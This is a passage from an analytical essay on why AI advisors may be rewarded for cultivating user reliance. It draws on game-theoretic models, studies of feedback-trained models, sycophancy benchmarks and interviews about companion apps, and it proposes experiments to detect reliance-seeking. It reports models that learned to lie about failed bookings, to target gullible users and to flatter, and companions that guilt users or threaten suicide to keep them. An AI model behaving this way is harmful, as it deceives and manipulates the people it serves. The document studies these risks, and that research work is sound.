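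Greater ability also means we can no longer assume that a model would be unable to carry out a long plan to influence someone if it had a reason to. That assumption is separate from the short-sightedness objection, which is that the model has no such reason.

### Planning by the model and the incentive itself

The objection that today's models are too short-sighted to plan for reliance holds up fairly well. Preference training, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, gives no reward for a user's reliance next month, and in the clearest documented case of training on live reactions, a chatbot learned to say goodbye. A claim that a present-day assistant flatters a driver today in order to guide the driver next month needs direct evidence about that assistant, such as behaviour that changes depending on whether the driver will return. The main reason for caution is Turner's point that the goals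 a system learns may not match its reward, both in what they favour and in how far into the future they extend.

The objection that today's advisors don't look far ahead is much weaker when applied to the incentive itself. An advisor doesn't need to look ahead to be rewarded for flattery that users like immediately, and a short horizon can even help flattery persist because the later loss of trust isn't counted. When cultivating reliance does lose some immediate approval, training on single replies doesn't expose the model to the incentive, but a company that compares versions over a month can still select for it. Nobody involved has to intend this, since a product team may see only that users of one version came back more often.

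The longest period over which a company measures its users and then changes the advisor because of what it finds is therefore a better guide to the advisor's full horizon than the reward for a single reply. When Meta chose the Love reaction, it took account of users' activity up to two weeks after their first day, although the link between the reaction and that activity was weak. If developers succeed in training on retention, as Han and colleagues hope to, the training horizon will be at least that long.

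## Reliance earned by good advice and reliance obtained in other ways

An advisor that gets people to rely on it more does not obviously wrong them if its advice is good. Suppose a navigation assistant knows the roads better than the driver and has no goal except getting the driver to work on time. When the driver follows it instead of guessing, the driver is more likely to arrive on time, which is the goal they share. People don't usually blame a doctor for wanting patients to act on a correct diagnosis. On this view, an incentive to be relied on is a fault only in an advisor that gives bad advice or has a goal of its own.

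This defence works for some reliance, but an advisor that shared the person's goals would rarely have reason to maximise reliance.

### What a well-meaning advisor would aim for

Suppose a person faces 100 decisions. In 80 of them, the advisor is right 95 percent of the time and the person, deciding alone, 80 percent. In the other 20, the advisor is right 50 percent of the time and the person 90 percent. A navigation assistant could be in this position if it had excellent traffic data for main roads but a poor map of the lanes near the driver's home.

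| How the person uses the advice | Correct in the 80 | Correct in the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| Always follows it | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Follows it only in the 80 | 76 | 18 | 94 |

Guo and colleagues would call 86 the baseline, the better of the person's and the AI's separate results. If nothing else distinguishes the decisions, the benchmark is 94, the best result anyone could get by choosing between their answers. Working together can therefore add at most 8 correct decisions, and only if the person knows when to follow the advice. Someone who follows it in a random 80 percent of decisions gets 85.2 right on average, slightly fewer than someone who always follows it.

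An advisor whose only goal is the person's results does best if the person ignores its recommendations in those 20 cases. Suppose a second advisor gives the same recommendations, but its developers reward it for each one the person follows. It scores 80 if the person relies on it selectively and 100 if the person always follows it, even though always following it leads to eight more mistakes.

This is consistent with Oberman's Lemma 1, under which more reliance never hurts an advisor that can recommend the person's own choice. The well-meaning advisor can welcome full compliance if it returns the 20 decisions to the person by saying "use your own judgement here". If neither the advisor nor the person can tell which decisions those are, the advisor still does better with full reliance (86) than with none (82).

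People also care about how much effort a decision takes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully rational person who follows an AI they know to be less accurate than they are if deciding alone takes too much effort. The person decides alone only if their lead in accuracy exceeds the effort of deciding divided by what is at stake. If being right rather than wrong is worth an hour of someone's time, a lead of 40 percentage points justifies up to 24 minutes of thought. An advisor that took account of the person's time would therefore hand back fewer decisions than one that only maximized the number of correct answers.

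Holstein and colleagues tested how incentives affect reliance by having 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. A bonus for correct independent answers, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced overreliance and improved results. When the bonus was offered on every photograph, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The way people are paid can thus make them rely too much or too little on an advisor, whatever the advisor's aims.

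Whether an advisor hands back the decisions it handles badly is still a useful test of its aims, and a better one than how much people rely on it. But a well-meaning advisor can fail the test by overrating its own ability, and a self-interested one can pass it because admitting ignorance can make people follow its advice more often. Suppose people follow a self-interested advisor in 70 of 100 decisions when it claims to know everything. If admitting ignorance in 20 of those decisions leads people to follow it in 95 percent of the other 80, they follow it 76 times.

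### A robot that lowers its partner's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that aims for less trust when less is better. The robot and a person cleared a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. The robot couldn't observe trust directly, so it estimated trust from what the person did and chose actions to maximize the team's total reward.

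The team earned 3 points if the robot moved the glass successfully, lost 9 if it broke the glass, and got 0 if the person stepped in. In experiments where the robot never dropped anything, a short-sighted version reached for the glass first because that offered the most points, and people who didn't yet trust it stopped it. The version that planned around trust moved the bottles first and left the glass until people trusted it more, and people stepped in significantly less often with this version.

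The best plan changed when the robot was likely to fail. With these rewards, the robot should be allowed to take the glass only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. A robot that succeeds half the time loses the team 3 points on average when an overly trusting partner lets it try. Chen and colleagues found that their robot would sometimes deliberately fail with a bottle so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Failing with a bottle it could have moved gives up 1 point, which is worthwhile here if it raises the chance of the person stepping in by more than a third. This is the reverse of a cultivating message, because the robot gives up a point now to make the person rely on it less later.

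Sharing a person's goals doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, though. The robot arm couldn't speak, so it corrected its partner's trust by failing on purpose, whereas a language model could state that it is unreliable at the task. *ToP-ToM* (2023), another paper on robots that plan around trust, describes simulated partners who do the opposite of what a robot advises when they distrust it. A robot planning around such partners manipulated them in ways that harmed the longer relationship, and its designers had to change its policy to prevent this.

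The robot in the table-clearing task also earned trust by clearing bottles before it reached for the glass. A robot that meant to break the glass would have had reason to clear the bottles first too.

### Good advice from a hostile advisor

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how someone can come to trust an advisor whose motives they don't know. They can judge the advisor only by its conduct, so it becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful. A hostile advisor therefore also has a reason to tell the truth, until it would gain more from a lie than from keeping its reputation.

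For example, suppose a lie gains the advisor 1 if the person follows it, and one lie ends the relationship. Truthful advice brings no direct gain, but each truthful message closes a tenth of the gap between the current reliance share and 1. The share starts at 0.2, and the advisor's discount factor is 0.9. An immediate lie is worth 0.2 on average. After one truthful round, the share is 0.28 and a lie is worth 0.252 after discounting. The advisor gains most by lying after four truthful rounds, when the share is about 0.48 and the lie is worth 0.312.

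If the advisor knows that a decision ten times as important will follow twenty truthful rounds, it does better to wait and lie about that decision, because the lie will then be worth about 1.10. A patient advisor, with a discount factor of 0.99, also waits, telling the truth for 21 rounds even if every decision matters equally.

A person who understood this would learn nothing about the advisor's aims from those truthful rounds, because a friendly advisor would have sent the same messages. The rounds show that the advisor is competent. The person also benefits from the truthful advice while it lasts, and Sobel uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But a good record on small matters is weak evidence about how the advisor will act on a large one. The selective-reliance test has the same weakness, since a hostile advisor can leave the person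 to make every decision except the one it cares about.

### Good aims and bad advice

Bad advice also doesn't prove that an advisor has bad aims, because an advisor with good aims can have a reason to give it. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the advisor may want exactly what the person wants, but the person can't rule out that the advisor is biased and always pushes the same way.

Suppose a driver suspects that a toll company is paying the assistant. A paid assistant would always recommend the toll road, while an honest one would recommend whichever road it believed to be faster. Recommending the toll road therefore makes the driver more suspicious, even if that road turns out to be faster, because a paid assistant would have recommended it either way.

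That suspicion weakens the assistant's later advice. Suppose each road is equally likely to be faster and an honest assistant's information is right 90 percent of the time. If the driver thinks the assistant is 80 percent likely to be honest, a recommendation of the toll road raises the driver's confidence in that road from 50 to 77 percent. If the driver thinks the assistant is only 20 percent likely to be honest, the same recommendation raises that confidence to 54 percent. An honest assistant with important advice to give next week may therefore do better to recommend the free road today, even though it knows that road is slower. Morris proves that when later decisions matter enough, the advisor's messages in the first round carry no information.

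Here the advisor seeks reliance even though it has no goal of its own. The assistant cares about its reputation only because it wants the driver to heed good advice later, but the driver still gets a worse answer today. Morris finds that concern for reputation also makes a biased advisor less extreme, and that early advice can help the person learn which kind of advisor they have. Any of these effects can be the largest, depending on the circumstances.

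Che, Dessein and Kartik describe a related distortion in *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), where an advisor tilts its recommendations toward what the other party will accept. An assistant may know that a narrow lane is the fastest way, but expect the driver to dismiss it and stay in the traffic jam. It then has a reason to recommend a slower main road that the driver will take. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the advisor has learned which recommendations people find believable.

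### When people can ask another source

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) finds that the effect of a second source of advice on an advisor's incentive to build reliance depends on what that source recommends. In the model, a person forms an estimate by averaging their own belief with an advisor's recommendation and, some of the time, a personal AI's answer. The advisor can predict the AI's answer. Its loss is the squared distance between the person's final estimate and a target, which may be the truth or whatever suits an institution.

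In one version, the advisor always states its target openly but can pay to make the person trust it more. It pays if and only if the cost is at or below a threshold:

threshold = (1 − p) × G₀ + p × G₁

Here p is the probability that the person asks the personal AI, G₀ is how much the extra trust reduces the advisor's loss without the AI's answer, and G₁ is how much it reduces that loss with the answer.

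For example, a driver believes the ring road takes 40 minutes, and the assistant's target is 30 minutes. The driver gives the assistant's figure the same weight as their own belief and estimates 35 minutes. If the assistant's weight tripled, the driver would estimate 32.5 minutes. The squared error would fall from 25 to 6.25, so G₀ is 18.75. The table shows the threshold when the driver gives a personal AI's answer the same weight as their own belief.

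| Personal AI's answer | Driver never asks it | Driver asks half the time | Driver always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18.75 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 40 minutes | 18.75 | 23.6 | 28.4 |

If the personal AI agrees with the assistant, it also moves the driver toward the assistant's answer, so extra trust is less valuable to the assistant. If it agrees with the driver's original belief, the assistant has more to overcome and will do more to gain trust. With these weights, more frequent use of the AI lowers the threshold if the AI's answer is between about 4 and 36 minutes, and raises it otherwise. Competition from other sources can therefore lead an advisor to do more to gain trust, especially when those sources disagree with it.

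The threshold is the same whether the ring road really takes 30 minutes or the city invented the figure to keep cars off the bridge. In this model, we therefore can't infer anything about an advisor's aims from its willingness to invest in trust. The investment might be clearer explanations or an independent certificate, which could help the driver in other ways.

Liu and Sinchaisri also let the advisor choose what to say, with trust held fixed. If the assistant's target is the true figure of 30 minutes, it tells the driver 20, because the driver will average this with 40. If the driver also always asks a personal AI that answers 40, the assistant says 10, and the driver's estimate is again 30. A second opinion therefore gives no protection if the person always asks for it and the advisor can predict it. It limits the advisor most when the advisor can't tell whether the person will ask. In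 this example, the advisor's loss is largest when the driver asks on 60 percent of mornings. The model assumes that the driver takes every figure as an honest estimate, but a driver who caught the assistant exaggerating would presumably stop believing its figures.

### A kind advisor and what the person can guarantee

To consider an advisor whose motives are not in doubt, Oberman returns to the example of the hard and easy tasks, now with a benevolent advisor that always recommends the hard one. The person then earns 1 in every round at any reliance share, as they would without advice. But their guaranteed value is still 1 − ε, the same as with an advisor that always recommends the easy task.

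Oberman's overall measure of loss is zero here because it credits the advisor with the value its good behaviour adds above the worst case. The lost guarantee still counts as a loss of control because "the person could not resist if it stopped."

Oberman takes the underlying idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). On that view, people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master, who may live undisturbed for years but is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Applied to advice, freedom as non-domination means that having a kind advisor doesn't make a person free if they would follow a bad one just as readily.

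One objection is that people often consent to a fall in what they can guarantee for themselves, and are right to. A patient takes the tablets a cardiologist prescribes, and an airline passenger's guaranteed value during the flight is close to zero. If every such fall made people less free, it would be hard to explain why they choose these arrangements and seem better off for them. Pettit's view allows for this because he objects to arbitrary power. The patient can change doctors, and the doctor answers to a licensing board and the courts.

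In the 100-decision example, the risk of relying on an advisor depends heavily on whether the person can stop. Someone who relies selectively on a good advisor, following it in 80 decisions and making the other 20 alone, gets 94 right. If the advisor turned hostile and was always wrong, a person who kept following it in the 80 would get only 18 right in total. Relying on it would then beat deciding alone, on average, only if the chance of hostility were below about 16 percent. But if the person noticed after ten wrong recommendations and went back to deciding alone, they would get 74 right, and relying on the advisor would be better on average as long as the chance of hostility were below 60 percent.

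Oberman's guaranteed value leaves out this way of escape, because it holds the reliance share fixed while the advisor gives the worst possible advice. That is too pessimistic for a patient with a second doctor nearby, but closer to the truth for a driver who no longer has another route in mind, or for someone who can't tell bad advice from good. Suppose that by the time the person noticed the ten wrong recommendations, lack of practice had cut their unaided accuracy from 80 to 60 percent in the 80 cases. They would then get 60 right in total, and the highest acceptable chance of hostility would fall from 60 to about 35 percent.

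Consent also becomes a weaker justification for reliance as the reliance grows. A driver who agreed to follow an assistant in unfamiliar cities may, a year later, follow it everywhere without having decided to. The comparison with the cardiologist is fair as long as the driver could still get to work without the assistant's advice.

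## What trained models and their users have been observed to do

A driver can come to rely on an assistant for directions everywhere, even if the assistant does nothing to encourage it. To find out whether assistants contribute to such reliance, researchers have studied what models write after being trained on approval, and how people respond to it. Both lines of work have produced clear findings, some of them alarming. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to find out whether a model encourages reliance in order to gain influence later.

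### Training a model on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They set up four kinds of conversation, each one or two exchanges long:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and approves of replies that encourage it.
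- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to disapprove if the chatbot mentions it.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which raises their later ratings.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion, and approves of agreement.

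Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Training went in cycles:

1. The current version of the chatbot talked with the simulated users.
2. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings.
3. A training method called KTO, which can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
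4. The new version began the next cycle, until ratings stopped rising.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training kept nearly all its replies harmless. Within a few training cycles, the model was encouraging users to take drugs, steal or use violence, and sometimes explaining how. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering, and many more of them went ahead. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from the Gemma-2 family, including the largest.

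Users are unlikely to all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy training with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful replies. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 percent of the population, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

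The behaviour is hard to find when a model targets few users. If a model gave harmful replies to 2 percent of users, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful replies. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

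The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate people when manipulation earns approval. They are weaker evidence about reliance, because the ratings mostly rewarded replies that pleased the user at once. A traveller who reaches the airport and finds there is no ticket will probably rely on the chatbot less afterwards. The conversations about harmful actions are closer to what the incentive argument describes, because the chatbot's first message changed what the user did, and the user's experience then raised the ratings of later messages. A system planning for later approval would behave the same way, although in these conversations the approval came in the next exchange.

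### Sycophancy in released models

The researchers chose what the simulated users would approve of, so the results matter more if the signals that companies use in training reward the same things.

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. This one rewarded replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or tell the user what to do. They collected 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick among them. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, whereas the simulated users' preferences would have pushed Claude towards them.

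Sycophancy is common in released models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

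In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a public backlash over its sycophancy. The version of GPT-4o in the comparison, from November 2024, predates that update but also told some of the Reddit writers that they had done nothing wrong, so the update can't have been the only source of the problem. The withdrawal is evidence that a company will act when sycophancy is obvious enough for users to complain, but it isn't evidence that users had come to rely on the model more.

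Sycophancy in a released model also doesn't prove that training on approval caused it, because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. Williams and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how much sycophancy comes from that writing and how much from training on approval.

### Whether models leave decisions to the user

Agreement is only one way a message might build reliance. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that support users' ability to shape their own lives. They sent every model 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each listed fault. Three of the behaviours bear closely on reliance.

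| What earns a high score | Average, all models | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an important life decision to the user | 39% | Anthropic's models 60%, xAI's 18% |
| Helping a student reach an answer without giving it | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62% (the highest), GPT-5 43% (OpenAI's highest) |
| Declining to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 94%, Claude 4 Sonnet 13% |

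When users asked a model to make a major decision for them, it typically expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Students who asked for guidance without the answer typically got a detailed explanation that ended with the answer.

The averages are low, but the differences between models are more informative. The Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on declining close relationships, which is evidence that training on approval doesn't inevitably teach models to hold on to users. The later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives not to keep building models that refuse, but the scores alone can't show what Anthropic changed or why.

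Models may also score low because they do what users ask, which is a simpler explanation than reliance-seeking. The simulated users asked for a decision or a relationship and gave reasons for wanting it. xAI's models fit this explanation. They did worst on leaving decisions to the user and declining relationships, the two behaviours that most require refusing a request, but did well on the other four, which are mostly compatible with following instructions.

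People also disagree about what a good reply is. In a check with 468 human raters, o3's scores agreed with the average human score better than individual raters agreed with one another. Each test covers a single message, so it can't show whether a model behaves differently with someone who has used it for a year. The newest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Scores fell so far between two generations of Claude that these results are a poor basis for guessing how later models behave.

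### What one conversation does to trust

The sycophancy researchers also ran two experiments on how people respond. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read an AI reply that said the writer was either right or wrong. In the other, 800 participants chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed one version of the AI to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

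After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Their trust in the AI's competence and reliability was 8 percent higher, and their trust in its moral character was 9 percent higher. In the experiment with written replies, both kinds of trust were 6 percent higher.

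The experiments behind these figures compared an AI that took the participant's side with one that took the other side. An AI that asked questions and weighed both sides might have earned as much trust as the sycophantic one. The results therefore show that people trust an AI more when it supports them than when it criticizes them, but they don't show that flattery is the best way to earn trust. The experiments also measured only what participants said they would do, not whether they came back or took the AI's advice about anything else.

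Participants in both groups called the AI objective, fair or unbiased about equally often. Earlier calculations suggested that suspicious users could reduce the incentive to build reliance by rating flattery lower. That protection is weak if people mistake flattery for an honest assessment.

### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* studied everyday use in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations and summarized groups of them. In a check against human labels, more than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level.

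The main measure was disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent), which would be 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

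Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

Disempowerment potential is not the same as reliance. The researchers don't count deference as harmful in itself, and they don't consider people disempowered if they lose the skill of navigating by the stars after getting GPS. They recorded dependence separately, as a factor that might make harm more likely. They rated it moderate if a user had difficulty functioning without the AI and severe if the user couldn't get through the day without it. In one group of severe cases, users consulted Claude before nearly everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Conversations with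 stronger signs of dependence more often had moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

In the summaries of such conversations, users asked what to say to a partner or an employer, Claude wrote a complete script, and they accepted it with little change, then returned for the next step. In most of these conversations, users kept delegating at about the same level instead of handing over increasingly important decisions. Conversations that risked creating false beliefs were more likely to escalate. In those conversations, users mostly brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, and Claude confirmed it.

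Some users appear to have acted on what Claude told them. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 percent. Some people in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, while those who showed signs of regretting their actions rated theirs well below average. Users can thus give high ratings to conversations that harmed them if they don't notice the harm.

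The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Part of the increase came from more conversations on risky topics, but the share also rose within those topics.

The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but the increase took months, and a new model would probably change conversations at once. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in an AI. Or fewer people may have left ratings to complain about mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right.

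A rising share of such conversations also doesn't show that anyone came to rely on Claude more. The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so the share could have risen because new users were more dependent than existing ones, even if no individual's reliance changed.

### Following the same people for weeks

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of safety testing, because some risks become visible only over many conversations. For example, a gradual increase in mentions of low mood could be a warning, even though a single mention may mean little. The longest of the five controlled studies they describe lasted 12 weeks, while the driver in Oberman's example stopped checking directions over the course of a year.

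In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's wish to continue using relationship-seeking models diverged from how much they enjoyed them. Gausen (2025) adds in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, that emotional conversations with the models lifted people's mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. Gausen also describes a loop in which attachment to the AI and distress at being separated from it reinforced each other.

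Because the researchers controlled how much relationship-seeking behaviour each model showed, the trial can show that this behaviour caused changes in people, and it is better evidence than a trend in ordinary use. But the changes concern attachment, and someone can miss an AI companion without taking its advice about money. The loop of wanting something more while enjoying it less is typical of addiction, but it does not amount to a diagnosis.

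Another of the institute's studies, in which 77,000 people talked to various models, provides evidence that messages can change what people think. According to Gausen, frontier models increased persuasion by 12 to 16 percentage points, and additional training made small, freely available models about as persuasive. A developer who wanted a persuasive advisor would therefore not need the most capable model. However, the researchers chose the goal in these studies, so the results concern what models can do, not what they have a reason to do.

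Mitchell and colleagues point out that controlled studies have weaknesses of their own. Some participants drop out, and those who stay know that researchers are reading their conversations. Participants also talk to the AI on the study's schedule rather than when they want help, so these studies may miss people who start asking an assistant about everything during a sleepless month.

### Companions that discourage people from leaving

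Reports about companion apps describe the behaviour that looks most like a deliberate attempt to make people rely on an AI. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Most used apps designed for companionship or role-play, such as Replika and Character.AI, but some used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

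Many of the companions' messages kept the conversation going or discouraged the user from ending the relationship:

- When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.
- A woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam began to doubt her decision during the farewell conversation.
- A woman visiting her boyfriend received notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else.
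- Another companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up.

Participants also said that their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. The Meta chatbot trained on heart reactions instead learned to ask fewer questions and say goodbye early, so findings about one product may not apply to another.

Chen and Hiniker interpret such messages as designs that serve companies at users' expense, because companies profit when people invest in the relationship. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from interviews and chats, not company records or training data. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a user-created character based on a mentally ill man in a book. A model imitating that character might have made the threat even if its developer gained nothing from keeping the user. Jealous lovers are common in fiction, so a model that has learned to play a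 lover may also produce possessive messages by imitation.

The researchers recruited through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the 16 interviews can't show how common the behaviour is. The chats also included mixed signals. When one participant told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people, the companion encouraged her but added that she would always have it until then.

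### Why this evidence doesn't reveal the reason

None of these studies shows a model encouraging reliance because it would gain influence. To show this, an experiment has to change the value of future reliance and nothing else. These studies varied other things, such as who gave the ratings or how friendly the model was, or only observed ordinary use.

Each main finding therefore has an explanation that doesn't involve seeking later influence. A model may flatter because raters liked flattery, write a script because a user asked for one, or act jealous because it is playing a jealous character. The evidence about users has the same limitation. If trust rises after a flattering conversation, the flattery may have caused it, but flattery out of habit would have the same effect as flattery meant to gain influence.

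Williams and colleagues' finding that models target particular users has a similar explanation, though it seems more strategic. The model learned that certain replies to certain people get a good rating immediately. A system that gave no weight to the future would learn this too.

A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of why it replied as it did, either. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, though it sometimes expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. In rare cases, it stated harmful aims outright. But a model's notes need not reflect what produced its reply, and the researchers suspect that training had distorted the notes to justify whatever earned good ratings. A note about gaining influence would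 therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that this aim produced the reply. The absence of such notes wouldn't be reassuring either.

### An experiment that varies the future

Oberman's threshold model suggests a better test, because it predicts that an advisor's behaviour will change with session length even if the reward for each message stays the same. Researchers could train separate copies of a model on simulated users whose reliance follows a known rule, with no memory between sessions. They would train each copy to maximise total approval over a session, using a different session length for each copy. Raters who didn't know which copy they were reading would then count the messages that build reliance at the expense of a good answer.

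In Oberman's example, a cultivating message lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and closes 1 percent of the gap to full reliance, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the user starts with no reliance, the best policy includes no cultivating messages in a 15-round session but at least one in a 16-round session. The other rows of the table cover longer sessions.

| Rounds in the session | Cultivating messages under the best policy | Share of all messages |
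|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 60 | 34 | 57% |

A real experiment should compare session lengths much further apart than 15 and 16 rounds. If a good answer to a user with no reliance earns 1, answering throughout a 16-round session earns a discounted total of about 11.2, and the one cultivating message adds only 0.002. No practical training method would detect such a small advantage. In a 60-round session, cultivating adds about 0.88 to a total of 19.1, which training could plausibly detect. If models can also use mild flattery with almost no loss of reward, cultivation may increase gradually with session length instead of jumping at a threshold.

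A rise with session length wouldn't be enough by itself. In a long session, a model learns more about the user and may flatter more simply because it knows which compliments work. Memory between sessions creates the same problem, since a model that remembers a user may please them better without valuing their future reliance at all. Researchers could deal with this in several ways:

- They could stop two sessions at the same point, with identical conversations so far, and tell the model that either 5 or 50 rounds remain. A habit of pleasing people should produce the same next message in both cases.
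- They could keep the length fixed but move the model to a different user after every message, so that any reliance it builds benefits another copy. This is the context swapping that Krueger and colleagues used.
- They could include simulated users whose approval doesn't rise with reliance. If a model cultivates these users just as much, later approval isn't the reason.

The timing of messages would also help show whether a model is following the best policy or flattering by habit. In a 60-round session, the best policy is to send 34 cultivating messages first and then 26 plain answers. There is no reason for habitual flattery to stop after round 34.

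A negative result would be harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, which suggests that their method couldn't learn well over longer periods. The result also can't be compared with Oberman's threshold unless we know how fast messages build reliance. At the rates in the table, an advisor has no incentive to cultivate reliance over ten rounds, but if each message closed 10 percent of the gap, three rounds would be enough to give it one. Researchers would therefore need to show that their training method can teach a model to accept an equally delayed reward in a task that involves no influence over people. Otherwise, a failure to learn could explain why the model didn't cultivate reliance.

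### A test of referrals

This experiment would detect a model that seeks reliance to win approval. To detect one that seeks reliance to influence what people do, researchers could check whether it stops sending users to better sources when those referrals would reduce its later influence.

Suppose researchers give a navigation assistant the goal of keeping cars off the old bridge. A driver asks where to find live news about road closures, and the best source is a rival app. A driver who hears about the rival will use it for all directions over the next month. The researchers run the same conversation under three conditions:

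1. The bridge will be closed for the next month. The assistant then loses nothing by naming the rival, because nobody can drive over the bridge anyway.
2. The bridge will stay open. Naming the rival costs the assistant a month of influence over the driver's route.
3. The bridge will stay open, but the driver will come back to the assistant whether or not it names the rival.

The driver's question and the best answer are the same in every condition. If the assistant names the rival when the bridge is closed and when the driver will return anyway, but not when naming it would keep the driver from returning, then later influence explains the difference. With 200 conversations in each condition, a fall from 80 to 60 percent in how often the assistant names the rival would be more than four standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

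Giving the assistant a goal makes the test clearer, but the test would then show only that a model with such a goal infers that it should keep the driver, not that released assistants have such goals. To test a released assistant, researchers could leave out the goal and vary only whether a referral would end the relationship.

Even a clearly positive result would not show whether the advisor's aims are good or bad. The honest assistant in Morris's model gives a worse answer today so that the driver will listen next week, when the advice matters more. An assistant that did not mention the rival app because it expected to give the driver better directions would fail the referral test in the same way as one that cared only about the bridge.

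## Which limits on an advisor remove the incentive

Developers can limit an advisor without first finding out why it encourages reliance. A limit may remove the advisor's incentive to build reliance, or it may only cap the harm that incentive causes, and some limits do neither. The proposed limits either restrict how people use the advisor or change what its training rewards.

### Checking the advisor once

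Suppose a safety team finds that drivers ignore a new navigation assistant, and certifies before release that the assistant's reliance share is 0. The team also requires that no message change the probabilities of what happens next by more than the current reliance share. Oberman calls this kind of check static boxing, after the practice of "boxing" an AI by restricting how it can act, and proves that it guarantees almost nothing about later losses.

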